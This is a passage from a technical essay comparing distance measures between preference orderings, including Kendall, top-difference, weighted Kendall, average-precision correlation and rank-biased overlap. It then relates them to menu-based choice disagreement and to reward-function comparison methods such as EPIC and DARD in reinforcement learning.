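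2^a + 2^b − 2^(c + 1)

menus, and the distance is the sum of these numbers over all outcomes. (The counts include the set containing x alone, but it cancels out.) The formula needs only comparisons between pairs of outcomes, so the time it takes grows polynomially with the number of outcomes, as it does for the Kendall distance.

For strict orderings the formula is even shorter. The number a is then the number of outcomes below x in Ana's ordering, so it takes each value from 0 to n − 1 once, and the terms 2^a add up to 2^n − 1. Ben's terms also add up to 2^n − 1. The distance is therefore 2(2^n − 1) minus the sum of 2^(c + 1) over all outcomes x, where c is the number of outcomes below x in both orderings.

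For P and Q, this number is 9 for dish 1, 8 for dish 2 and 7 for dish 3. It is 0 for each of the other seven dishes, because Q reverses their order. The sum is 1,024 + 512 + 256 + 7 × 2 = 1,806. Subtracting it from 2 × 1,023 gives 240, which is twice the 120 menus that reverse bubble sort gives.

The same idea yields Baldiga and Green's probabilities without any sorting. Two strict orderings both choose x from a menu of k outcomes if the other k − 1 all come from the c outcomes below x in both orderings. There are C(c, k − 1) such menus for each x. P and Q therefore make the same choice from 36 + 28 + 21 = 85 of the 120 three-outcome menus and different choices from the other 35.

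### The largest possible distances

A distance of 240 is hard to interpret without the maximum possible distance. Between strict orderings of n outcomes, the largest top-difference distance is 2(2^n − n − 1), which is 2,026 for ten outcomes. Two orderings are this far apart when one is the reverse of the other, because their top-ranked outcomes then differ in every menu with at least two outcomes. The distance between P and Q is 12 per cent of this maximum.

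With ties, the distance can be larger. Nishimura and Ok prove that the maximum is then n·2^(n − 1) + 2 − 2^h − 2^(n − h), where h is n/2, rounded down if n is odd. This is 5,058 for ten outcomes and 26 for four, compared with 22 for strict orderings of four outcomes. One person might like the train and the bicycle equally, followed by the bus and then the taxi, while another likes the bus and the taxi equally, followed by the train and then the bicycle. The distance between them is 26, so they are farther apart than two people with opposite strict orderings. Yet they could both take the train when only the train and the bicycle are available, whereas people with opposite strict orderings never make the same choice. Comparing distances between preferences with many ties and distances between strict orderings as if they were on one scale would therefore be a mistake. If preferences may also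 have gaps, Nishimura and Ok know only that the maximum is at least as large as it is with ties.

### Klamler's distance between choice functions

Nishimura and Ok acknowledge that Klamler (2008) proposed a predecessor to their distance in *A distance measure for choice functions*. A choice function lists what someone chooses from every menu, whether or not a preference lies behind the choices. Klamler's distance between two choice functions counts the outcomes in each menu that are chosen under only one of the functions, then adds these counts over all menus. It also applies to someone who takes the train over the bus, the bus over the taxi and the taxi over the train, and who therefore has no ordering. When the choices do come from preferences, it is the top-difference distance. Klamler (2006), in *On Some Distance Aspects in Social Choice Theory*, had already given a formula for a distance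 of this type in terms of the strict orderings behind the choices.

Klamler also claimed that his distance was the only one to satisfy five axioms. Carpentiere, Giarlotta and Watson (2024), in *Christian Klamler's "A distance measure for choice functions"*, showed that it does not satisfy all five. One axiom requires that adding the same outcomes to both people's choices from a menu leaves the distance unchanged. Suppose one person chooses {x₁, x₂} from a menu of four and the other chooses {x₃, x₄}, so the distance is 4. Adding x₂ and x₃ to both gives {x₁, x₂, x₃} and {x₂, x₃, x₄}, and the distance falls to 2. Requiring the added outcomes to be new to both sets repairs the axiom.

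The other error matters more for weighting menus. Even with the repaired axiom, infinitely many distances satisfy all five axioms, because each menu's contribution may depend on its size. For instance, menus of two could count three times as much as menus of five. To single out Klamler's distance, Carpentiere and colleagues had to add the requirement that the smallest possible disagreement counts as 1 on every menu. Equal weights for all menus therefore don't follow from general conditions on distances, and letting the weights vary with size gives much the same flexibility as Baldiga and Green's size distribution.

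### What the counts leave out

None of these measures accounts for how bad a different choice is. Nishimura and Ok allow weights on outcomes, but these don't solve the problem, because each menu on which two strict orderings choose differently adds the weights of both chosen outcomes to the distance. Suppose an eater values three dishes at 10, 9 and 1, and an analyst uses these values as weights. If the eater gets the second dish instead of the first, the eater loses 1 in value and the distance grows by 19. Getting the third dish instead of the first means losing 9, but adds only 11 to the distance.

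Counting every menu once is also a strong assumption. It amounts to tossing a coin for each outcome to decide whether it is available, and tossing all the coins again if fewer than two are. With a hundred outcomes, more than 99.9 per cent of menus then have between 30 and 70 outcomes, and menus of two or three almost never occur. Two orderings that agree on the first ten places would lead to different choices on fewer than one menu in a thousand, however they rank the other ninety outcomes. Counting every menu once may be reasonable for a large shop with about half its range in stock at any time. The Kendall distance is a much better guide for someone who usually decides between two options, if any two are about equally likely to come up.

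## Can disagreement across menus be reduced to weights on pairs?

The Kendall distance counts every discordant pair once, even if the two outcomes almost never appear on the same menu. An obvious improvement is to give more weight to pairs that appear together more often. When every menu has two outcomes, this can measure exactly how often two orderings lead to different choices. When menus are larger, fixed weights on pairs only give bounds on that frequency, and weights on positions in the ranking often do better.

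### Charging each menu to a discordant pair

If two orderings choose differently from a menu, x under the first and y under the second, then x and y are a discordant pair. We can therefore assign each menu that produces different choices to exactly one discordant pair. Adding up the probabilities of the menus assigned to each pair, over all discordant pairs, gives the choice disagreement exactly.

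A menu assigned to the pair x and y must contain both of them, and every other outcome on it must rank below x in the first ordering and below y in the second. If m outcomes meet this ranking condition, the pair accounts for 2^m menus, of which C(m, k − 2) have k outcomes.

Ana and Ben, for example, have three discordant pairs and choose differently from four menus. The bicycle-taxi pair accounts for two of these menus, the one with only those two options and the one that also includes the bus. The other two pairs account for one menu each. Ana and Carla also have three discordant pairs, but theirs account for four, two and one menus, so they choose differently from seven.

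In the canteen, P and Q disagree about every pair of dishes from 4 to 10. For two of these dishes, m is the number of dishes numbered between them:

| Difference between the dish numbers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discordant pairs | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 21 |
| Menus charged to each | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | |
| Menus in all | 6 | 10 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 32 | 120 |

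Reverse bubble sort gave the same numbers, from place 10 up to place 5, because it changes the choice from each menu only once, directly from one ordering's choice to the other's. The swap that changes the choice must therefore exchange those two outcomes, so the menus that a swap affects are exactly those assigned to its pair.

The weight of a pair depends on both orderings. Between P and Q, dishes 4 and 5 account for one menu, because Q ranks dishes 6 to 10 above dish 5. If we compare P with an ordering that swaps only dishes 4 and 5, the pair accounts for 32 menus, because both orderings rank dishes 6 to 10 below the pair.

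### Why fixed weights fail

A small example shows that no fixed weights can avoid this problem. Suppose the only menu is {a, b, c}. The orderings a, b, c and a, c, b both lead to choosing a, and they differ only on the pair b and c, so this pair must have a weight of 0. The orderings b, c, a and c, b, a also differ only on that pair, but they lead to different choices, so the pair must have a weight of 1.

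The list of discordant pairs is the same in both comparisons, so any formula that uses only this list, whether a sum or something more complicated, must give the same answer for both.

The same conflict arises whenever some menu of three or more outcomes has a positive probability. Let x and y be two outcomes on such a menu. Swapping them at the top of an ordering changes the choice from every menu that contains both, but swapping them at the bottom changes only the choice from {x, y}. The resulting choice disagreements differ by the probability that a menu contains x, y and at least one other outcome, which is positive.

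Fixed weights on pairs therefore reproduce the choice disagreement exactly only if every menu has two outcomes. The weight of a pair is then the probability that it is the menu, and these probabilities can differ between pairs. If a commuter often chooses between the train and the bus but rarely between the bicycle and the taxi, the first pair gets more weight.

### A bound from joint availability

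The swaps at the top and at the bottom also show how large and how small a pair's contribution can be. A discordant pair accounts at most for all the menus that contain both outcomes, and at least for the menu that contains nothing else. Adding up over the discordant pairs gives

sum of P(the menu is {x, y}) ≤ choice disagreement ≤ sum of P(the menu contains x and y).

The probability on the right is the joint-availability weight of the pair. These weights are the smallest fixed ones that always give an upper bound, because two orderings that differ only in the order of their top two items, x and y, have a choice disagreement equal to that pair's weight. With ten dishes, the bound needs 45 weights, compared with the 1,013 probabilities of a full menu distribution.

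The bound is most useful when discordant outcomes rarely appear together. Suppose the canteen serves dish 4 only on Mondays, dish 5 only on Tuesdays and so on up to dish 10 on Sundays, along with some of dishes 1, 2 and 3. No two of the seven lower dishes are on the same menu, so all 21 discordant pairs of P and Q have a weight of 0, and P and Q always choose alike.

If every menu of k outcomes is equally likely, each pair is on the menu with probability k(k − 1)/(n(n − 1)). With K discordant pairs, the bound is therefore

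K·k(k − 1)/(n(n − 1)) = k(k − 1)/2 × normalised Kendall distance.

The factor k(k − 1)/2 is the number of pairs on a menu of k outcomes, so the bound is the average number of discordant pairs on a menu. It is exact if each menu has at most one discordant pair and any such pair consists of the outcomes that the two orderings rank first on that menu. P and R meet this condition because their only discordant pair is at the top. For them, the bound is k(k − 1)/90, which is the true value for every menu size.

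The bound can exceed the actual disagreement even when only one pair is discordant. Swapping dishes 9 and 10 in P also creates a single discordant pair and gives the same bound, but it changes the choice only when the menu is {9, 10}. If all ten dishes are always available, the bound is 100 per cent although the choice never changes.

A bound of 100 per cent or more says nothing, and with large menus even a small Kendall distance is enough to produce one:

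| Outcomes on the menu | Share of discordant pairs at which the bound reaches 100% |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 20 | 0.5% |

For P and Q on menus of three, the bound is 140 per cent, but the true choice disagreement is 29 per cent. Part of the excess comes from counting menus with several discordant pairs more than once, since only 82 per cent of menus have any discordant pair. The rest comes from menus where both orderings rank another dish above the discordant ones.

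When some outcomes are available more often than others, the bound can distinguish comparisons that the Kendall distance treats as equal, but it can also get them the wrong way round. Suppose the train is available on 95 per cent of days, the bicycle on 90, the bus on 80 and the taxi on 30, all independently of each other. The table compares the joint-availability weight of each discordant pair with the probability of the menus actually charged to it:

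| Comparison | Discordant pair | Joint availability | Menus charged to the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | bicycle, bus | 72% | 2.5% |
| | bicycle, taxi | 27% | 1.4% |
| | bus, taxi | 24% | 0.1% |
| | Total | 123% | 4.0% |
| Ana and Carla | train, taxi | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| | bicycle, taxi | 27% | 1.4% |
| | bus, taxi | 24% | 0.1% |
| | Total | 79.5% | 30.0% |

(These are shares of all days, including the 2 per cent with fewer than two options.) Judging by the bound, Ben's choices might differ from Ana's more often than Carla's do, but they differ much less often. Ana and Ben both prefer the train to everything else, so their discordant pairs matter only on the 5 per cent of days without a train. Knowing this, we can multiply the bound for Ana and Ben by 0.05, which lowers it to about 6 per cent. A little information about the top of the orderings can thus tighten the bound a great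 deal.

*Generalized Distances between Rankings* (Kumar and Vassilvitskii, 2010) defines a distance with the same form as this bound. Each item has a weight, and each discordant pair counts as the product of its two items' weights. If the weights are the probabilities that the items are available, and availability is independent, the distance is the joint-availability bound. The distance was designed for comparing lists of search results, where the weight represents how relevant a document is.

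Kumar and Vassilvitskii also consider giving each pair a fixed weight that depends on how different the two items are, so that swapping two nearly identical documents can count for little. Because these weights are distances between items, they have to satisfy the triangle inequality. Kumar and Vassilvitskii prove that the weighted count also satisfies the inequality, but their proof doesn't require the weights to do so. The joint-availability bound is therefore a semimetric even when its weights violate the triangle inequality, as they do when two outcomes are often available together but never alongside a third.

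### Weights on places

Farnoud and colleagues attach weights to places in the ranking instead of pairs of outcomes. Their weighted Kendall distance is the smallest total weight of any series of neighbour swaps that turns one ordering into the other. They prove that a semimetric has this form exactly when it satisfies neutrality and a weak version of betweenness. When two orderings disagree on more than one pair, the weak version requires only that some third ordering between them has distances to the two that sum to the distance between them.

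Burak Can proposed a similar approach in *Weighted distances between preferences* (2014). From two conditions, he derives a class of semimetrics that weight disagreements by their position in the ranking. Only one member of this class, which he calls the path minimizing function, is a metric that generalises Kemeny's distance.

Finding the series of swaps with the lowest total weight can be slow, but Farnoud and colleagues give a quick method for weights that never increase from the top of the list to the bottom. It swaps neighbours to move the target ordering's best outcome up to first place, then its second-best outcome up to second place, and so on.

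This method also connects their distance with choice disagreement. Like reverse bubble sort, it changes the choice from any menu at most once, because each swap moves up the outcome that the target ranks highest among those not yet in their final places. The swaps therefore form a minimal path in the sense of Baldiga and Green, with the same number of swaps at each place as reverse bubble sort. The weights in their formula for choice disagreement never increase down the list, so the formula gives a weighted Kendall distance whenever all menus of the same size are equally likely.

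Weights on places can match disagreement exactly only if all menus of the same size are equally likely. Under a weighted Kendall distance, swapping the last two outcomes in an ordering must move it the same distance whichever outcomes they are. This swap changes only the choice from the menu of those two, so all menus of two must be equally likely. Swapping the two outcomes just above the last one changes the choice from one menu of two and one menu of three, so all menus of three must also be equally likely. Continuing up the ordering gives the same result for every menu size.

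Weights on positions in the ranking are therefore not enough when some options are available more often than others, as for a commuter whose trains run daily and whose taxis rarely turn up. In general, the effect of swapping two adjacent outcomes depends on the pair and on which outcomes rank above it. Ten outcomes would require 45 × 256 = 11,520 weights, far more than the number of menus, so it would be simpler to use the menu distribution directly.

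Nishimura and Ok compare weighted Kendall distances with their own family of distances, which counts every menu once but can give outcomes different weights. They prove that, for strict orderings of at least three outcomes, the only distance in both families is the top-difference distance, which weights all outcomes equally. Under this distance, a swap at place i costs 2^(n − i + 1), twice the number of menus it affects, so the weights halve at each step down the ordering.

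For a distance in Nishimura and Ok's family to be a weighted Kendall distance, the outcomes must have equal weights. If two orderings differ only by swapping a and x in the last two places, the choice differs only on the menu {a, x}, so the distance is the weight of a plus the weight of x. If the swap is between a and y instead, the distance is the weight of a plus the weight of y. A weighted Kendall distance makes these equal, so x and y must have the same weight.

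Nishimura and Ok regard this as a further sign that the top-difference distance is the most important member of their family. But the distance is unique only because every member of the family counts each menu once. If the probability of a menu can depend on its size, many other weighted Kendall distances also measure choice disagreement, and weights that halve at each step are one case.

### Which menus suit which weights

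Since each size distribution fixes the weights, one can also work backwards from a set of weights to the menus for which they would be right:

| Weight of a swap at place i, up to a constant factor | Menus for which it is right |
|---|---|
| The same at every place | Two outcomes |
| n − i | Three outcomes |
| C(n − i, k − 2) | k outcomes |
| Multiplied by 1 − q at each step down | Each outcome available with probability q, independently |
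| Halved at each step down | All menus equally likely |
| 1/(i − 1) | Size k with probability proportional to 1/(k(k − 1)) |
| 1 at place 2, otherwise 0 | Everything always available |

All of these assume that menus of the same size are equally likely. The fourth row is perhaps the most useful, because weights that shrink by a constant factor are common. A swap at place i changes the choice if both outcomes are available and the i − 2 outcomes above them are not. If each outcome is available with probability q, this happens with probability q²(1 − q)^(i − 2), so each step down multiplies the weight by 1 − q. Ignoring occasions with fewer than two available outcomes multiplies all the weights by the same factor.

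Farnoud and colleagues use a factor of 0.9 for their list of the ten best cities. Swapping Melbourne and Vienna at the top then has a weight of 1, and swapping Toronto and Calgary in fourth and fifth place has a weight of 0.9³, or about 0.73. (They give 0.66, which is the weight one place further down.) These weights would be right if each city were available with a probability of one in ten. Nearly three-quarters of the menus that offer a choice would then have just two cities. Someone who expects to choose from most of the list would need weights that fall much faster down the list.

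Another of their examples shows what the factor can change in a vote. Five voters rank candidates A to E as follows:

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | D, A, B, E, C |
| 2 | D, B, A, C, E |
| 3 | A, D, E, B, C |
| 4 | B, C, A, E, D |
| 5 | E, C, A, B, D |

Kemeny's method gives the order A, D, B, E, C. When Farnoud and colleagues use weights that shrink by a factor of two-thirds, D moves ahead of A and the rest of the order stays the same. They attribute this to the weights emphasising a candidate's strong results and playing down the weak ones.

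The explanation is more concrete in terms of menus, where a factor of two-thirds corresponds to each candidate being available a third of the time. When A and D are both available, the first two voters always choose D and the third always chooses A. The other two prefer A to D, but voter 4 chooses A only if B and C are both missing, and voter 5 only if C and E are both missing. Each of these conditions holds with probability 4/9, so D has two supporters and A has an average of 1.89. If each candidate were available less than about 29 per cent of the time, menus would be small enough for A to move back ahead.

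Place weights can also explain voting methods that award points according to a candidate's place on each ballot. *Distance Rationalizability of Scoring Rules* (Can, 2015) proposes a class of distances for this purpose. It also cites an earlier result about the Borda rule, in which points fall by the same amount at each place. The Borda winner is the candidate who needs the fewest neighbour swaps to reach the top of every ballot.

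Weighted swaps lead to other voting rules in the same way. If a swap between places i − 1 and i has weight w_i, then raising a candidate from place j to the top has total weight w_2 + … + w_j. If points also fall by w_i from place i − 1 to place i, the winner is the candidate who can be raised to the top of every ballot with the least total weight. If only the swap between first and second place has any weight, the candidate with the most first places wins. With four candidates and weights that halve at each step down (4, 2, 1), the places earn 7, 3, 1 and 0 points, which are also the numbers of menus from which the voter would choose the candidate in each place.

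Some weights don't match any menu distribution. Farnoud and colleagues suggest penalising only swaps that move a search result from one page to another, such as the swap between tenth and eleventh place. A swap between first and second place would then carry no weight. This makes sense for someone who reads the whole first page, but not for someone who takes the best available outcome, because a swap higher in the ranking is always at least as likely to change that person's choice.

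### Measures from search-engine evaluation

Researchers who evaluate search engines have long wanted to give more weight to the top of a list. Kumar and Vassilvitskii cite Yilmaz and colleagues among those who criticised Kendall's tau for penalising reversals near the top and bottom equally. Kumar and Vassilvitskii's own method assigns a cost to swapping neighbours at each position. For each item, they calculate the average cost per position of moving it from its position in one ranking to its position in the other. They then weight each discordant pair by the product of the two items' averages.

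This distance does not generally measure choice disagreement. A single swap at place i adds the square of that place's starting value to the distance, so to give swaps at places 2 and 3 the weights d_2 and d_3, the starting values must be √d_2 and √d_3. With three outcomes, moving the top one to the bottom then gives a distance of (√d_2 + √d_3)²/2. The choice disagreement is d_2 + d_3, which is larger unless the two weights are equal.

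This position-weighted distance can violate the triangle inequality, although Kumar and Vassilvitskii say that it satisfies it. With costs of 1 at place 2 and 0.1 at place 3, the distance from a, b, c to b, a, c is 1. Going through b, c, a is shorter, because the distance is 0.605 from a, b, c to b, c, a and 0.01 from there to b, a, c, for a total of 0.615. The proof converts weights on places into weights on items, but these item weights change with the two rankings being compared, as Kumar and Vassilvitskii point out.

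Average-precision correlation, which Yilmaz and colleagues introduced in 2008, is simpler. It compares a tested ranking with a reference ranking:

τ_AP = (2/(n − 1)) × (sum of A_i/(i − 1) for i from 2 to n) − 1.

Here A_i is the number of items above place i in the tested ranking that the reference also ranks above the item at place i. The formula gives the probability that the two rankings order a randomly drawn pair the same way, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, like Kendall's tau. The first item of the pair is drawn at random from all items except the one at the top of the tested ranking, and the second is drawn at random from the items above the first. Pairs near the top are more likely to be drawn because the second item is chosen from fewer candidates.

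With P as the reference, τ_AP is 0.33 for Q and 0.78 for R, compared with Kendall's tau of 0.07 and 0.96. The probability of drawing a pair in the wrong order is 33 per cent for Q and 11 per cent for R. These probabilities equal the choice disagreement if menus of size k occur with probability proportional to 1/(k(k − 1)). With ten dishes, 56 per cent of menus would have two dishes, 19 per cent three and 9 per cent four. Average-precision correlation is a reasonable guide to choice disagreement when most menus are small, as they are here.

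The match is exact whenever two rankings differ by one swap of neighbours, but not for all rankings. Choice disagreement is the same whichever ranking is the reference, but the probability of a wrongly ordered pair can change. It is 61 per cent if Ana's ordering is the reference and Carla's is the tested one. If the roles are reversed, it is 33 per cent, because the only wrongly placed item, the taxi, is then at the bottom of the tested ranking.

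Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, deal with lists that are incomplete or have only some items in common, such as the results of two search engines for the same query. Their measure, rank-biased overlap, compares the sets of items at the top of each list:

RBO = (1 − p) × (sum of p^(d − 1) × O_d/d for d = 1, 2, 3, …),

where O_d is the number of items that appear in the first d places of both lists, and p is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how quickly the weights fall. One can imagine a reader who looks at the first result and then continues to each further result with probability p. After stopping at depth d, the reader picks one of the d results at random. Rank-biased overlap is the probability that this result is also among the first d in the other list.

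If we treat the lists as identical beyond the tenth dish, the overlap with P is 0.89 for Q and 0.90 for R when p is 0.9. When p is 0.5, it is 0.96 for Q and 0.50 for R. A p of 0.9 corresponds to reading ten results on average, and a p of 0.5 to reading two. As p approaches 0, only the first place matters, as it does for someone who picks the best outcome from a full menu. For larger values, the measure suits people who look through several results better than people who take the best available one. It also assumes that the whole list is always available, so it can't account for menus without the top outcomes.

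## How should likely and reachable menus set the weights?

The joint-availability bound can rank two comparisons in the wrong order because it leaves out the rest of the menu. Whether a discordant pair changes a choice depends on whether both outcomes can be available in the same decision, how often they are, and whether the menu also contains an option that both orderings rank above both outcomes. Data about pairs can establish the first two but not the third.

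### A canteen with three menus

Suppose the canteen serves only three menus:

| Menu | Probability | P chooses | Q chooses | R chooses | Discordant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 7 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 and 7 (P and Q) |
| 2, 3, 8 | 0.25 | 2 | 2 | 2 | none |
| 1, 2, 9 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 and 2 (P and R) |

Q never leads to a different meal from P, while R does on 5 per cent of days. The Kendall distance suggests the opposite, and two obvious corrections do not put this right:

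| Measure | P and Q | P and R |
|---|---|---|
| Discordant pairs among all 45 | 21 | 1 |
| Discordant pairs among those that can appear together | 1 | 1 |
| The same pairs, weighted by joint availability | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Choice disagreement | 0 | 0.05 |

Only nine of the 45 pairs of dishes ever appear on the same menu. Removing the other 36 leaves Q and R tied at one discordant pair each, which is a clear improvement on 21 against 1. But weighting pairs by how often they appear together breaks the tie in the wrong direction, because dishes 4 and 7 are on the menu together fourteen times as often as dishes 1 and 2.

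Dishes 4 and 7 never appear without dish 1, which both orderings put first, so their order doesn't affect the choice. In general, two orderings lead to different choices from a menu exactly when it contains a discordant pair but no item that both orderings rank above both members of the pair. This is because two different choices always form such a pair, while both orderings rank a shared choice above every discordant pair on the menu.

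Adding up the pairs that pass this test would still count some menus more than once. On a menu of dishes 4, 5 and 6, for example, P and Q disagree about all three pairs, but only one lunch is different. We need the whole menu to find out whether a better dish is available, and once we have it, we can compare the two choices directly.

Setting the weights requires knowing how often each menu occurs, even if we know exactly how often each pair of options is available. Suppose one canteen serves dishes 1, 2 and 3 together on a third of days and a single dish on the others. Another always serves two of the three, with each pair equally likely. Every pair is available on a third of days in both canteens. But an ordering that differs from P only by swapping dishes 2 and 3 never leads to a different meal in the first canteen, while it does on a third of days in the second.

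### Sampling whole menus

The most direct method is to sample menus from the decisions that matter, record the outcome each ordering ranks highest in each menu, and report the share of menus on which these outcomes differ. This share estimates choice disagreement, as Baldiga and Green define it, under the distribution that produced the menus. The method doesn't require knowing the 1,013 menu probabilities, and the number of sampled menus needed for a given precision doesn't grow with the number of outcomes.

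The share needs a confidence interval. If R and P give different choices on 20 of 400 menus drawn from the three-menu canteen, the estimate is 5 per cent, and the Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95 per cent range of 3.3 to 7.6 per cent. For Q, which differs on none of the 400, the range is from zero to just under 1 per cent. The simpler formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, would give Q a range of zero width, wrongly implying certainty that the choices never differ.

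It helps to test all the orderings on the same menus. On 20 menus in this sample, only one of Q and R departs from P, and it is always R. If Q and R were equally likely to depart from P, a result this one-sided would occur about once in 500,000 samples. So a few hundred menus are enough to show which ordering is closer to P in practice, although estimating R's disagreement to within one percentage point would take about 1,800.

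These calculations assume that the menus are independent draws. If the canteen changes its menu weekly, 400 working days contain only 80 independent menus, so the interval should be wider. The sample must also come from the period and the people of interest. A record of summer lunches is a poor guide to what the canteen serves in winter.

Where no one has recorded the menus, we can simulate them, but the simulation must reflect which options are missing at the same time. In the earlier example, Ana and Ben chose differently on 4.0 per cent of days, with the train, bicycle, bus and taxi available independently on 95, 90, 80 and 30 per cent. Suppose instead that ice causes all the train cancellations and also makes cycling impossible. The train and the bicycle can still be available on 95 and 90 per cent of days, but on a day without trains Ana and Ben can choose only between the bus and the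 taxi. If these two are still independent of the ice and of each other, Ana and Ben differ on 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 1.2 per cent of days. Each option is available as often as before, but they choose differently less than a third as often.

### When the data contain only pairs

Existing tests often consist of comparisons between two outcomes, collected for some other purpose. Importance weighting can correct for pairs that are more or less common in the test than in use. Each tested pair gets a weight equal to its probability in use divided by its probability in the test. The weighted share of discordant pairs then estimates the share that would arise in use.

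Suppose a test of a reward model has 1,000 pairs, of which 50 are of a kind that makes up 90 per cent of real use. If the weights match real use and add up to one, each of these 50 common pairs has a weight of 0.9/50 = 0.018, and each of the 950 rare pairs has a weight of 0.1/950, or about 0.0001. If the reward model agrees with the reference on 30 of the common pairs and 855 of the rare ones, its unweighted accuracy is 88.5 per cent, but its weighted accuracy is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 90% = 63 per cent.

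The correction makes the estimate much less precise. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted pairs that would give about the same precision. The usual formula is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which here is 1/(50 × 0.018² + 950 × 0.000105²), or about 62. The margin of error on the weighted accuracy is therefore about 12 percentage points either way, compared with 2 for the unweighted figure. Hardly any of the information comes from the 950 rare pairs. If the testers had chosen 900 common pairs and 100 rare ones, all the weights would have been equal and the effective sample would have been the full 1,000.

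Weighting cannot make up for a kind of pair that is missing from the test. It also leaves the test comparing pairs rather than menus. In the three-menu canteen, the pair of dishes 4 and 7 would get fourteen times the weight of the pair of dishes 1 and 2, and Q would again seem farther from P than R is.

Weights on whole menus do not have this defect. If a test drew the three menus equally often, weights of 2.1, 0.75 and 0.15 would restore their true frequencies. R differs from P on a third of the tested menus, each with a weight of 0.15, so the estimates would correctly be 0.05 for R and zero for Q.

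The loss of precision can be severe in long sequences of decisions. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) discuss methods that use records of decisions made under one rule to estimate how well another rule would do. They note that importance weighting can have a large variance and is unbiased only if the rule that produced the records is known. The variance can be large because the weights multiply from step to step. If a new rule always takes an action that the old rule took half the time, only one in 1,024 ten-step records matches the new rule, so a million records include fewer than a thousand usable ones.

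### Menus in sequential decisions

When a decision has several steps, the options at the start are policies, which are rules for what to do in every state that might arise. An outcome is reachable from a state if some policy can bring it about from there. The menu in a state is the set of outcomes reachable from it.

In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) give an example with three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as A is reachable, the agent goes there, which is what the user wants. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least favoured state. The orderings have one discordant pair, B and C, in both situations, but choice disagreement rises from 0 to 100 per cent.

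Reachable menus shrink as the agent acts, so it matters when we record them. Suppose dishes 1, 4 and 7 are at a counter on the left of the canteen, dishes 2, 3 and 8 are at a counter on the right, and nobody can go back after choosing a side. At the door, all six dishes are reachable. Someone with ordering P goes left for dish 1, and someone with ordering R goes right for dish 2. An observer who records menus only at the counters would find no disagreement, because both orderings rank dish 1 highest on the left and dish 2 highest on the right. Yet the two people never eat the same dish. The observer should record the menu at the door, when both counters are still reachable.

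If actions have uncertain results, a policy leads to probabilities of outcomes rather than one definite outcome. An ordering of outcomes is then not enough to determine the choice, because it doesn't settle whether a likely small gain is worth an unlikely large loss. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible, instead use reward functions. A reward function assigns a number to every transition, which consists of a state, an action and the next state.

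*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) describes a form that the menu can take in this setting. A policy's occupancy measure lists how often the agent can expect to make each transition, counting later transitions for less. Multiplying each entry by the reward for that transition and adding the results gives the policy's expected total reward. The set of all occupancy measures that policies can produce is therefore a menu, and the agent looks for the one with the highest total.

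A transition that no policy can make has an entry of zero in every occupancy measure, so its reward is always multiplied by zero and cannot affect the choice between policies. Often the great majority of conceivable transitions are impossible. A 10 × 10 grid with four actions has 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 conceivable transitions, but Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) point out in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that an agent that can only step to a neighbouring cell will make fewer than 400 of them.

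### The dispute over impossible transitions

In principle, we can sample menus here too, by training a policy on each reward function and comparing what the two policies do. Gleave and colleagues object that training takes a lot of compute and that a policy may do badly because training failed, even though the reward function was right. They propose a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares the reward functions directly.

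The comparison must ignore differences that cannot change the best policy. One is scale, since doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Another is potential shaping, which assigns a value Φ to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor for later rewards. Over a long sequence, these additions cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state.

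EPIC removes the shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is the average over an action A and two states S and S′, each drawn independently. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1. Because S and S′ are independent, the average includes many transitions that the agent could never make, such as jumping from one end of a maze to the other.

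Gleave and colleagues deliberately include transitions that are impossible in training, since these may be possible where the agent is later used. They also prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much reward an agent can lose by following the best policy for the other reward function. The limit is proportional to a number K, which depends on the distribution of transitions used to calculate the correlation. K must be large enough that K times each transition's probability in that distribution is at least its probability under either of the two best policies. Giving probability to impossible transitions leaves less for the others and makes K larger, so for the correlation they recommend a distribution that covers all plausible transitions broadly and leaves out unlikely or impossible ones.

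One of their experiments shows why the set should not consist only of transitions that agents usually make. In a maze where the agent must go around a wall to reach a goal, they tested a reward function they had designed, called Mirage. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. On transitions from a randomly moving agent, the EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.017, less than half the distance for a reward function learned from examples (0.036). On transitions from an expert, Mirage's distance was almost zero. But a policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4, compared with −5.5 for the learned reward function and −5.2 for the true one. Random agents seldom visited the spot and experts had no reason to, but it was reachable. When the transitions came from a mixture of both agents, which visited more of the maze,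 Mirage's distance rose to 0.397.

Wulfe and colleagues criticize EPIC for including impossible transitions in its averages. A learned reward function is reliable only for transitions similar to those in its training data. If a household robot has never jumped across a room, the reward that the function assigns to such a jump is arbitrary, but it still affects the EPIC distance.

Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance or DARD, replaces the independent states with states that a model of the environment predicts. The adjusted reward is

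R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S′′)],

where S′ is a state that can follow s, and S′′ is one that can follow s′. The last term may still contain impossible transitions, since S′′ need not be able to follow S′, but they are close to possible ones.

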